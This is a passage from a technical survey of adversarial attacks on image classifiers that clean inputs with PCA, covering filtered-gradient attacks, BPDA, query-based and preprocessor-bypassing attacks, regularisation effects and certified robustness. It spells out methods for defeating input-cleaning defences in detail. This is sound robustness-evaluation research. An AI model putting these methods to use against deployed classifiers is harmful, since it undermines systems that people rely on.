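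This is called a "filtered gradient attack" because the attacker filters the gradient. If the retained patterns are waves that vary slowly across the image, the result is a low-frequency attack, with a smoother perturbation than usual.

The filtered version, $P\,\nabla L(x)$, differs from the exact gradient, $P\,\nabla L(\hat{x})$, in using the gradient at the uncleaned image $x$, which the classifier never receives. For a linear classifier this makes no difference, because the gradient is the same everywhere. For a network it can matter a lot, because cleaning can change an image more than a typical attack does, and the network's gradient can be quite different that far away. If an attacker repeats the steps, the filtered version also follows the loss of the network without the cleaning step, so the attack may stop when the network misclassifies the attacked image, even though it would still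 classify the cleaned version correctly.

Shaham and colleagues use the filtered gradient in a single FGSM step, $x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(P\nabla L(x)))$. The derivation gives a perturbation made only of retained patterns. Taking the sign suits an L∞ budget, but it moves the perturbation partly out of the retained subspace.

The paper's PCA defence computes new components for every image, but the derivation of the attack assumes a fixed set. In the paper's list of steps, the attacker denoises the gradient, which is equivalent to the derived operation when $P$ is fixed. But if the attacker runs single-image PCA on the gradient as though it were a photograph, the procedure finds the gradient's own leading components, which may differ from those of the picture. The paper doesn't specify which version it tested.

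### BPDA and the identity

An attack on a network computes the loss in a forward pass, from the image to the output, and the gradient in a backward pass, from the output to the image. Some cleaning steps, such as rounding, have no usable gradient. As the input changes gradually, the rounded output stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. For such steps, Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA, which uses the real defence in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass.

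The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input. A defender wants the cleaning step $c$ to leave ordinary images nearly unchanged, so $c(x) \approx x$, and the attacker assumes that its derivative is close to that of the identity as well:

$$\nabla_x L(c(x)) \approx \nabla L(v)\ \text{ at }\ v = c(x).$$

In practice, the attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result and applies that gradient to the uncleaned image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, calls this the straight-through gradient estimator.

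Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than one with exact gradients. The forward pass has to use the real defence, so that the attacker knows at every step what the classifier receives and whether the attack has succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes was many times less effective, or didn't work at all, probably because the attacker is then attacking a different system.

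Shaham and colleagues used the identity for all their cleaning methods, including PCA. The table compares the possible gradients:

| Attack | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the cleaning | $\nabla L(x)$ |
| Filtered gradient | $P\,\nabla L(x)$ |
| BPDA with the identity | $\nabla L(\hat{x})$ |
| Exact, for a fixed $P$ | $P\,\nabla L(\hat{x})$ |

Approximating a fixed projection by the identity when computing the gradient can work poorly, even if the projection barely changes the image. In the worked example, the cleaned image differs from the original by 0.1, about 1% of its length. But the first classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the component that the projection discards, where the cleaning step's slope is zero and the identity's is not. An attacker who follows this gradient has to go a distance of 38.7 before the retained part of the perturbation is long enough to cause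 an error, compared with 3.92 for the exact gradient.

The attacker can fix this by removing the discarded part of the finished perturbation, which shortens it from 38.7 to 3.92 without changing the cleaned image. But if the perturbation has a fixed length budget, the discarded part uses up some of it throughout the search, so projecting the gradient at every step is better. This projection gives the exact gradient, so a fixed PCA step needs no BPDA. A weak result from BPDA with the identity is therefore poor evidence of how well such a step resists attack.

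Recent evaluations use both approaches. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) computes gradients through its own cleaning step and the object detector that follows it, and uses the straight-through estimator for four other defences. *PurSAMERE* (2026), whose cleaning step involves clipping and an iterative search, treats that step as the identity when computing gradients and uses 20 or 200 attack steps to compensate for the inexact gradient.

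### Components recomputed for each image

When the defender computes the components from the incoming image, the perturbation also changes the projection. Let $X$ be the image as a matrix with one row of pixels per line. Shaham and colleagues clean it by computing $\hat{X} = XP$, where $P$ now depends on $X$. A small change $dX$ has two effects:

$$d\hat{X} = (dX)P + X(dP).$$

The first term is the ordinary projection. The second comes from the change in the components, and for every retained component $i$ and discarded component $j$ it contains a piece divided by $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$. If the last retained component and the first discarded one have almost the same variance, that piece can become very large, and if their variances are equal, the derivative doesn't exist. Software that differentiates each eigenvector separately adds a numerical problem because it also divides by the gaps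 between pairs of retained components, even though these pieces cancel out in $P$.

Athalye and colleagues class gradients that fail because of numerical instability as "shattered" gradients, which BPDA can replace. A natural substitute here is the current projection. The attacker computes the components from the attacked image, treats $P$ as constant for one step, updates the image and then recomputes the components. This ignores the second term but, unlike using the identity, doesn't use perturbation budget on directions that the cleaning currently discards.

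Recomputing the components can also help the attacker because it can increase a perturbation's L2 length, which a fixed projection never does. Suppose components 36 and 37 have almost equal variance, the defender keeps only the first 36, and each of the two contributes a pattern of L2 length 0.5 to the picture. A tiny perturbation can swap their order, so that the cleaned picture loses one pattern and gains the other, a change of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. An attack that treats $P$ as constant misses this effect, so testing with it may overestimate the defence's robustness.

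### Thresholds, random choices and rounding

If the defender applies a variance threshold once, to the training set, the number of components $k$ is fixed and causes the attacker no difficulty. If the defender instead keeps 95% of each incoming image's variance, $k$ can jump as the attacker changes the image, and the gradient doesn't capture these jumps. The attacker can hold $k$ constant within each step and update it in the next forward pass, or try attacks aimed at several nearby values of $k$.

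This is easier because the retained subspaces are nested. For a fixed list of components, the first 20 belong to every larger selection, so cleaning with any $k$ of 20 or more leaves a perturbation confined to them unchanged. An attacker who doesn't know $k$ can choose the smallest plausible value, but the perturbation then has to be longer. The cleaned version of the original image still varies with $k$, so the attacker has to check that the attack works for each likely value.

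The same applies if the defender picks $k$ at random for each image. Athalye and colleagues attack randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Here the attacker averages $P_k\nabla L(\hat{x}_k)$ over the possible values of $k$, where $P_k$ and $\hat{x}_k$ are the projection and the cleaned image for that $k$. The average favours the leading components because every draw retains them.

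The identity works best as a substitute for rounding. If the defender rounds the rebuilt image to the 256 values of an ordinary image file, each pixel value moves by at most half a step, or about 0.002. The rounding function is flat on each step, but its average slope over many steps is 1, the same as the identity's. The attacker can use the identity for the rounding and the exact projection for the PCA. Clipping rebuilt pixels to the range from 0 to 1 blocks the gradient only for pixels outside that range, and the identity can replace clipping too.

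Saving the attacker's image to a file also rounds its values, which typically adds an error with an L2 length of about 0.063 on a CIFAR-10 image. If this error is spread evenly over the components, cleaning with $k = 512$ reduces it to about 0.026. The remaining error is small but not negligible next to the average perturbation of 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. An attack that stops exactly at the decision boundary could fail after saving, so the attacker should go slightly past the boundary and test the saved file.

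Athalye and colleagues offer another method for defences that clean an image through a long optimisation, whose gradients tend to vanish or explode. The attacker searches only among images that the defence leaves unchanged, using a function $h(z)$ that produces only such images. For a fixed PCA step, this function would be $h(z) = \mu + U_k z$. Searching over $x + U_k z$ is better because the attacked picture keeps the fine detail that a person sees in the original, while the classifier receives the same cleaned image as with $h(z)$.

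### Attackers without the parameters

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the exact matrix $P$ and the classifier. An attacker who knows only that the system uses PCA can estimate the components from similar images, attack a substitute system, send queries to the real one, or combine these approaches.

To estimate the defender's components, the attacker runs PCA on images like the defender's training images. The components don't need to match one by one, because $P$ depends only on the subspace they span and stays the same if two retained components swap places or mix. Errors matter most near the cutoff, where neighbouring components often have similar variances, so a different sample of images can easily mix a retained component with a discarded one. The attacker can reduce this problem by using fewer components than the defender probably keeps.

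For photographs, the attacker may not need PCA, since the leading components are roughly low-frequency waves. The attack in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) searches among such waves for L2 perturbations and among enlarged low-resolution patterns for L∞ perturbations. Most of such a perturbation should survive a cleaning step that keeps the low-frequency waves, although the attack wasn't designed to defeat PCA cleaning.

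*Transfer.* The estimated components still don't provide the classifier's gradient. One way to get a gradient is to train a substitute for the whole system, including the cleaning step. Carlini and Wagner simulate an attacker with limited knowledge by splitting the training data in half between attacker and defender, training a system on each half, and testing whether attacks on the attacker's system also fool the defender's. They tested a detector that reads a network's inner layers, against an attacker who knew the classifier. Of the MNIST attacks that barely fooled the attacker's system, 84% also fooled the defender's. Raising the confidence parameter increased this to 98% and made the perturbations 28% longer.

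For PCA cleaning, the substitute should include the projection. An attack computed on a substitute without it is the unaware attack, which may put most of its perturbation in the components that the cleaning discards.

*Queries with probabilities.* If the system returns class probabilities, the attacker can measure the gradient directly. Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, move the image slightly forwards and backwards along a direction $u$ and compare the losses:

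$$\nabla L \cdot u \approx \frac{L(x + hu) - L(x - hu)}{2h},$$

where $L$ is the loss of the whole system and $h$ is a small step. Doing this for every pixel value takes $2d$ queries per gradient, or 6,144 on CIFAR-10. To save queries, they compute principal components from representative data and measure the slope along only the first $k$ of them.

Against an undefended network, this shortcut loses the part of the gradient that lies in the other components. Single-step attacks using it still succeeded nearly 90% of the time with 200 to 800 queries per image, and iterative attacks reached 100% with about 8,000. Against a system with PCA cleaning, the components that the defender discards contribute nothing to the gradient. If the attacker's $k$ components span the defender's subspace, $2k$ queries recover the whole gradient, up to measurement error. On MNIST, a defender who keeps 40 components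 therefore reduces the number of queries an attacker needs to estimate the gradient from 1,568 to 80.

Many systems return only a label. The attacker can then start from an image with the wrong label and move it towards the original while keeping that label, using many queries near the decision boundary to find a good direction. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) shows that even ordinary resizing disrupts such attacks if the attacker ignores it. Many of the queries differ only in ways that the preprocessor removes, so the attacker learns nothing about the classifier from them.

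The "bypassing attack" applies the preprocessor to the image, runs an existing attack on the result, and then looks for the image closest to the original that the preprocessor turns into the adversarial one. With an ImageNet network and the common HopSkipJump attack, the average L2 distance between the original and adversarial images was 3.6 with no preprocessor. Shrinking images from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 pixels by keeping a regular sample of the pixels raised the distance to 16.5 for an attacker unaware of the preprocessor. The bypassing attack reduced it to 3.7.

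Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test PCA, but a fixed projection meets both of the conditions they set. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and its output varies continuously. It also makes the final step easy. For a linear preprocessor $M$, the closest image is

$$x' = x + M^+(v' - v),$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the processed images before and after the attack and $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix without one has. The pseudo-inverse of a projection is the projection itself, and $v' - v$ already lies in the retained subspace, so the attacker simply adds the perturbation to the original picture. To benefit from the bypass, the attacker has to search over the $k$ coefficients, because random changes to the pixels would again waste most of their length on discarded components.

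Rounding violates the continuity condition. For preprocessors that do this, Sitawarin and colleagues apply the preprocessor to each query before sending it, which steers the search towards changes that survive preprocessing. They then compute gradients through a smooth version of the preprocessor. The same approach would suit a cleaning step that combines PCA with coarse rounding.

They also show how to identify an unknown preprocessor. The attacker finds two almost identical images that receive different labels, so that nearly any further change would give them the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and makes changes to both images that it would remove. If the guess is right, the labels stay different. Identifying a typical resizing step took about 49 queries on average. For PCA, the attacker could add changes along the components thought to be discarded and narrow down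 $k$ by binary search. This would probably be less reliable than identifying a resizing method, which the attacker picks from a short list. The attacker has only an estimate of the components, and rounding pixel values to save the image adds small changes along the retained ones.

Other query attacks learn their search directions from gradients instead of images. *QEBA* (2020) computes many gradients on a reference model and applies PCA to them. Liu and colleagues train an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds it) on gradients from a reference model with a different architecture. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) treats the success of such searches as evidence that adversarial examples are abundant in low-dimensional subspaces, and studies why. Against PCA cleaning, the attacker should put an estimated projection in front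 of the reference model before computing the gradients. Otherwise the learned directions may suit an undefended classifier but lie largely in the components that the cleaning discards.

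## Robustness measured against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can confine the perturbation to the components that the defender keeps, so cleaning doesn't remove any of it. Any remaining protection must come from the classifier. A classifier trained on cleaned images can't use the discarded components, and training may also make it less sensitive to the retained ones. Experiments with informed attackers therefore mainly measure how training on cleaned images changes the classifier.

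### Projection as regularisation

Regularisation steers training away from certain solutions, usually those with large weights. Bhagoji and colleagues show that transforming the images does the same for a linear support vector machine. Such a classifier minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, half the squared length of its weight vector, plus a penalty for every training image that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Suppose the defender first multiplies every image by an invertible matrix $B$. Training on the transformed images then gives the same classifier as training on the original ones with

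$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^\top (B^\top B)^{-1} w$$

in place of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2$. The transformation changes the price of putting weight on each direction.

A projection has no inverse, but similar reasoning applies. Projection leaves the penalty for weight on the retained components unchanged and makes it infinite for the discarded ones. Cleaning the images and retraining therefore produces the best support vector machine that ignores the discarded components. This rules out the large weights that such classifiers tend to put on useful low-variance components. Bhagoji and colleagues found little relation between a component's variance and its weight after projection.

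Anti-whitening is a more gradual version of the same idea, shrinking the low-variance components instead of discarding them. The penalty for a weight of $a_i$ on component $i$ is $a_i^2/(2\lambda_i^c)$, where the defender chooses $c$. For two components with variances of 1 and 0.01, ordinary training penalises a given weight equally on either. With $c = 1$, the penalty is 100 times larger on the low-variance component, and with $c = 2$ it is 10,000 times larger.

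Bhagoji and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The attacker knew the whole system and took a single gradient step of fixed L2 length:

| | No defence | PCA, 40 components | Anti-whitening, $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unattacked digits | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Attack success, L2 budget 1.0 | 41.4% | 16.7% | 17.1% |
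| Attack success, L2 budget 1.5 | 72.4% | 39.2% | 34.4% |

Anti-whitening protected the network about as well as PCA and reduced accuracy less. Yet it is invertible, so it discards no information, and a network could undo it with larger weights. The gain in robustness in this test must therefore come largely from what the network learned. A stronger attack might have shown a clearer difference between the two methods.

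### An exact guarantee for linear classifiers

The guarantee for linear classifiers in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* can be restated as a safe distance for each image. Let $u$ again be the classifier's weights on the retained components, which are the rows of $W$, and let the margin $m$ be the classifier's score for the image, counted as positive when the label is right. The safe distances are

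$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_2}, \qquad \epsilon_\infty = \frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_1}.$$

No perturbation smaller than this can change the label, whatever the attacker knows. The distances are exact, because a slightly larger perturbation in the worst direction does change the label, unless the limits on pixel values rule it out. With more than two classes, the same calculation is repeated for each class other than the predicted one, using the difference between that class's weights and the predicted class's weights. The smallest result is the safe distance.

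For ordinary principal components, $\|W^\top u\|_2 = \|u\|_2$, so cleaning increases the L2 distance only if it leads to a classifier with a larger margin relative to its weights.

The safe L∞ distance also depends on how the weights are spread over the pixels. Sparse components concentrate the weight on fewer pixels, which increases the distance for a given L2 length and margin. Suppose $W^\top u$ has an L2 length of 1 and the margin is 1. If the weight is spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the absolute values add up to 28, and the safe L∞ distance is 0.036. If it is spread evenly over only 49 pixels, they add up to 7, and the distance is 0.143.

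### Simple classifiers gain, convolutional networks don't

Bhagoji and colleagues used the optimal L2 attack on their support vector machines, so no stronger L2 attack could change these results. Projecting the images onto 80 components raised the perturbation length needed to misclassify half of the MNIST test set from 0.16 to 0.95. At a budget of 0.5, attack success fell from 99.0% to 19.8%, even though the attacker knew about the projection. An attacker unaware of it succeeded only 2% of the time at the same budget, so this knowledge made the attack about ten times as successful.

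The gains were smaller for the network with two hidden layers and for a support vector machine trained on smartphone sensor readings, which classified what the phone's owner was doing. The table shows how much larger a budget an informed attacker needed to reach 60% misclassification:

| Classifier and data | Attack | Components kept | Increase in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, MNIST | Optimal L2 | 80 of 784 | 6 times |
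| Two hidden layers, MNIST | Single L2 step | 40 of 784 | 1.5 times |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | FGSM | 40 of 784 | 2.2 times |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 40 of 784 | 1.7 times |
| Support vector machine, sensor readings | Optimal L2 | 70 of 561 | 1.5 times |

The sixfold gain is large partly because the undefended support vector machine was so fragile. At a budget of 1.0, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded about 65% of the time against a small undefended neural network, while the support vector machine with PCA failed on about half of the test set at 0.95. PCA thus made the weaker classifier roughly as robust as the undefended network, which was also more accurate, at 97.5% against 90.6%.

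Carlini and Wagner trained 26 copies of the network with two hidden layers, keeping between 9 and 784 components, and attacked each copy with full knowledge of the defence. They measured the average L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example with a chosen wrong label. The most robust model kept 25 components, and fooling it took a perturbation nearly three times as large as fooling the model that kept all 784. But it was still less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence. It was also less accurate, as the fully connected models with 25 or more components reached about 97% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for an undefended convolutional network.

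This comparison could be faulted for changing the architecture as well as the defence, so Carlini and Wagner ran a second experiment. They rebuilt each digit from the retained components and trained a convolutional network on the rebuilt digits. When they kept at least 25 components, the network classified 99% of the unattacked digits correctly, but it was no more robust than the same kind of network trained on the original digits. They concluded that limiting the attacker to the first principal components is not an effective defence.

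The two papers disagree more about what to compare than about the measurements. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that PCA helps a fully connected network, and found a larger gain. Bhagoji and colleagues' convolutional network, which reached 98.9% without the defence, gained only marginally from it. PCA is an improvement for someone who has to use a linear or fully connected classifier, but almost anyone working with images can use a convolutional network, so Carlini and Wagner's comparison is more useful.

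Bhagoji and colleagues attribute PCA's failure to protect convolutional networks to the loss of local detail. That loss would explain lower accuracy, but Carlini and Wagner's convolutional network lost little accuracy and still became no more robust. A more likely explanation is that PCA corrects a weakness that fully connected networks have and convolutional ones mostly lack. The first layer of a fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights stay close to their random starting values along directions in which MNIST digits hardly vary, such as the black border. An attacker can exploit those weights, and PCA prevents this by removing those directions from the input. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so the strokes of the digits affect every weight during training.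 This is an inference, but training the fully connected network with a penalty on large weights would be an easy way to test it.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reports a related experiment on photographs. It compares an ordinary PGD attack on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with one restricted to the 2,452 lowest-variance components, leaving out the 620 that hold 99% of the variance. The restricted attack needed roughly four times the L∞ budget for a comparable success rate. The network was therefore vulnerable in the components that PCA would discard, but the attacker did much better with access to the others as well. The network had been trained on noisy images, which may have made it less sensitive to low-variance components than usual.

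### Gains under a stronger attack

In 2022, Al-Najjar and Megyeri reported that PCA made networks more robust on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, without citing either side of the earlier dispute. Their attack ran 100 steps of PGD through both the projection and the network, from 10 random starting points. It limited changes to 0.1 in L∞, 1 in L2 and 10 in L1 (the sum of the absolute changes). They tested a linear classifier and fully connected networks with one, two and four hidden layers of 256 units.

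The study compared PCA with two baselines that also reduced the image to $k$ numbers. One learned the reduction during training, and the other used a fixed random projection. Both were less robust than PCA under all three norms, so reducing the number of inputs doesn't explain the gain by itself. The choice of directions matters too. The first 16 principal components hold 75% of the variance, while 16 random orthogonal directions hold on average only about 2% of the energy of an MNIST image (16/784). The network has to amplify that 2% to classify the image, and it amplifies the attacker's changes along with it.

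Robustness peaked at an intermediate number of components, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST. PCA reduced accuracy on unattacked images when few components were kept and the network had no hidden layers, but the difference disappeared as the networks got deeper.

These results fit Carlini and Wagner's, since all of the networks were fully connected. Al-Najjar and Megyeri didn't test a convolutional one.

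Al-Najjar and Megyeri also combined PCA with adversarial training, using L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. PCA and the learned projection then gave about the same robust accuracy under L∞ attack, but PCA still helped under L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training. This suggests that adversarial training already provided most of the robustness PCA could add against L∞ attacks. Adversarial training by itself also improved robustness far more than PCA did. In the paper's plots, L∞ robust accuracy reaches about 60% on MNIST and 25% on Fashion-MNIST after ordinary training, and about 90% and 70% after adversarial training.

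### Sparse components

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue used a sparse PCA that keeps about 5% of the weights in each component, or roughly 39 of the 784 pixels on MNIST. They trained a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units on 100 to 200 coefficients. From CIFAR-10, they used greyscale versions of the aeroplane and frog photographs, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Their gradient attacks were FGSM, 40 steps of PGD and 20 steps of an iterative attack with momentum.

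On MNIST, sparse PCA did much better than ordinary PCA under L∞ attacks. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse PCA, while with ordinary PCA it was close to the 10% expected from guessing. The difference was even larger under the multi-step attacks. On the aeroplanes and frogs, accuracy was lower overall but again declined more slowly with sparse PCA. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy on unattacked images.

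This agrees with the L∞ formula, which favours weights concentrated on few pixels, although the exact guarantee doesn't extend to a network with hidden layers. The L2 results are less informative. Their budgets also stopped at 0.20, and perturbations that small would hardly affect many undefended MNIST networks. The undefended network in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments, for example, withstood about a third of Carlini-Wagner attacks at 1.0.

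The experiments don't test a network without a projection, so they show that sparse PCA beats ordinary PCA, but not that either beats having no defence. A convolutional baseline would be especially useful, given how well convolutional networks did in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

The advantage was also only slight under the Square Attack, which changes random square regions of the image and uses the model's output probabilities instead of gradients. This attack may have been weaker against both methods. But the advantage may also have shrunk because the gradients used in the other attacks were misleading, which is worth checking before relying on the large L∞ gains.

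### Cleaning without retraining

If the defender puts PCA in front of an existing network without changing its weights, the regularising effect disappears. PCA then makes an informed attacker's task harder only if the network relied heavily on the discarded components.

Shaham and colleagues tested single-image PCA on Inception-v3 against an attacker who knows the defence. They ran two attacks, the filtered gradient attack and BPDA with the identity, each as a single FGSM step. JPEG compression was the best of their cleaning methods under both attacks, as it mostly was when the attacker didn't know about the cleaning.

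The ranking is better evidence that PCA is a weak defence than that JPEG is a strong one. Both attacks use approximate gradients and take only one step, so they can't correct their errors. JPEG's rounding makes it particularly hard to approximate, so part of its lead may be due to a weak attack. A multi-step attack on PCA that tracks the components as they change would probably have lowered its robust accuracy further.

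### Why the reported gains differ

Even within one experiment, the size of the gain depends on how the researchers express it. Take Bhagoji and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner test on the network with two hidden layers:

| L2 budget | Attack success without PCA | With 40 components | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% | 2.2 times |
| 1.5 | 90% | 63.8% | 1.4 times |

The defence looks better at the smaller perturbation budget, because the attack's success rate can fall further there. With the defence in place, the attacker needs a budget 1.4 times as large to reach 90% misclassification (2.16 instead of 1.5) and 1.7 times as large to reach 60%. All of these figures are correct, but how strong the defence appears depends on which one is reported.

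The paper's introduction overstates one result. It lists reductions in attack success of around 2 to 50 times among the findings that hold against an attacker with complete knowledge. But the reduction of nearly 50 times, from 99% to 2% at a budget of 0.5, was measured against an attacker unaware of the defence. For the informed attacker at the same budget, the reduction was fivefold.

Carlini and Wagner's threefold gain and Bhagoji and colleagues' 1.7-fold gain are for the same architecture, but the tests differed. Carlini and Wagner kept 25 components instead of 40, required the attack to produce a chosen wrong label rather than any wrong label, and averaged the distance over all images. That average gives extra weight to the images that are hardest to attack, whereas a 60% threshold is unaffected by how hard the remaining 40% are to attack.

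The results also depend on the data. All of the clear gains on images for fully connected networks come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where each picture shows a single centred object on an empty background. Such images barely vary in many directions, so a projection can remove those directions while losing little information. Photographs vary at least a little in every direction. Carlini and Wagner didn't test Bhagoji and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10, because they considered only MNIST suitable for a network without convolutions.

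### Certified robustness for photographs

PCA has helped convolutional networks on photographs in a different role, as part of a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 length below

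$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, for example, the safe distance is about $1.28\sigma$. The defender estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a safe distance at least as large as a stated budget.

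Stronger noise increases the safe distance for given probabilities, but it also makes the images harder to classify. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem by projecting the noisy images onto principal components. They kept 200 components in each colour channel, which reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 600. The projection removes about 80% of the noise's energy and little of the picture. The noise can therefore be about 2.3 times as strong in each retained direction for the same total length, since $\sqrt{3072/600} \approx 2.3$.

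One experiment compared smoothing with and without a PCA projection, using ResNet-32, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Both versions used adversarial training. At an L2 budget of 1.0 and a certified accuracy of at least 35%, the network with the projection classified about 65% of unattacked images correctly, against about 50% without it. At very small budgets, smoothing without the projection did better, because PCA slightly lowers accuracy.

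This doesn't contradict Carlini and Wagner. The projection helps here because it removes random noise that the defender added, while the smoothing protects against the attacker's perturbation.

Awasthi and colleagues also used sparse PCA to obtain guarantees for L∞ budgets. The defender converts a safe L2 distance into a safe L∞ distance by dividing it by the greatest L2 length that an L∞ perturbation of size 1 can have after projection. On CIFAR-10, this length is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ without a projection and at most 30.2 with their sparse projection, so the same L2 guarantee gives an L∞ guarantee about 1.8 times as large. Their L∞ budget limits the change to each coefficient of the image's discrete cosine transform rather than to each pixel, so the result can't be compared directly with the usual limit of 8/255.

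Pfrommer and colleagues likewise project CIFAR-10 images onto 450 components and smooth the classifier inside that subspace. If the smoothed classifier's safe distance there is $R$ and $P$ is the projection, no perturbation $\delta$ with $\|P\delta\|_2 \leq R$ can change the label, however large the part of $\delta$ in the discarded components. Accuracy on unattacked images was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing.

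The reported improvement is in the volume of the region where the label is guaranteed, which exceeded ordinary smoothing's by a factor of about $10^{1200}$. Volume is a poor guide to security in so many dimensions. Doubling the region's extent along each of the 2,622 discarded components would multiply its volume by about $10^{789}$ without moving the edge nearest the image. The safe distance inside the retained subspace was similar to ordinary smoothing's. An informed attacker with an L2 budget aims for the nearest edge, so the guarantee against this attacker is about as strong as ordinary smoothing's.

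### Compared with adversarial training

The usual test for CIFAR-10 defences is now AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a large adversarially trained network with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under this test. The network was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

Smaller networks do less well, but still far better than an undefended one. A ResNet-18 reached 50.5% with a fast form of adversarial training in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 98 RobustBench models for this budget, which averaged 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy averaged 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a closely related architecture.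 Adversarial training therefore tends to reduce clean accuracy more than PCA does in the MNIST experiments.

None of the PCA experiments described here reports robust accuracy on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task at 8/255, but the effect of PCA there can be roughly estimated. The best relative gain in the PCA literature for a neural network was on MNIST, where PCA nearly tripled the change needed to fool a fully connected network. Tripling the average L2 change of 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner needed on an undefended network would raise it to 0.51, but a budget of 8/255 allows up to 1.74, more than three times as much. Even that gain would probably leave most images open to attack, and convolutional networks have shown no such gain.

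Bhagoji and colleagues suggested combining PCA with adversarial training, since the two don't interfere. Al-Najjar and Megyeri's results only partly support this, because PCA added protection against L1 and L2 attacks but not against the L∞ attacks used in training.

PCA was clearly a more effective defence than adversarial training for a linear support vector machine. Bhagoji and colleagues found that retraining the classifier on attacked digits hardly made it more robust, probably because a linear classifier has too little flexibility to fit both the ordinary digits and the attacked ones.

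## Adaptive attacks on other input-cleaning defences

Only a few experiments have attacked PCA cleaning directly, so much of the pessimism about it comes from results on other defences that clean an image before classifying it. Many of those defences lost most or all of their reported protection once someone designed an attack specifically for them.

### Image transformations

In their 2017 paper, Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 that classified 76% of unattacked images correctly:

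- Cropping and rescaling cuts 30 random pieces out of the image, enlarges them and averages the network's answers.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels.
- JPEG compression runs at quality 75 out of 100.
- Total variation minimisation drops half of the pixels at random and rebuilds a smooth image that fits the rest.
- Quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a store of a million patches taken from ordinary photographs.

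In Guo and colleagues' tests, the attacker never knew about the transformation. With an unchanged network, cropping restored the right label for 40–60% of attacked images, and total variation minimisation and quilting did so for 30–40%. Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed images and let the attacker compute perturbations on the retrained network alone. When the Carlini-Wagner attack changed images by 6% of their L2 norm, accuracy was 48% with total variation minimisation, 41% with cropping and 31% with quilting. They describe these defences as fairly robust "in the white-box setting", although the attacker knew only the network.

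Guo and colleagues argued that a transformation protects best when it is random and hard to differentiate, like total variation minimisation and quilting, because the attacker then can't build it into the attack. They expected a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, to be weak because gradients pass through it. PCA cleaning does even worse by this standard because it is linear and has no randomness.

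Athalye and colleagues showed that neither property was enough. They used BPDA with the identity against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, averaged gradients over random crops against cropping, and combined the two techniques against total variation minimisation and quilting. They first reproduced the reported robustness on Inception-v3, where the strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy at the smallest budget, 1% of the image's L2 length. At the same budget, their attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced their chosen wrong label every time. A perturbation of that size typically changes each pixel value by about 0.005, or 1.3/255.

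The same paper broke several other defences that alter the input. One resizes the image at random and pads it with a random border. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned which images are probable, to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that works like the marks on a thermometer, but it doesn't clean the image.

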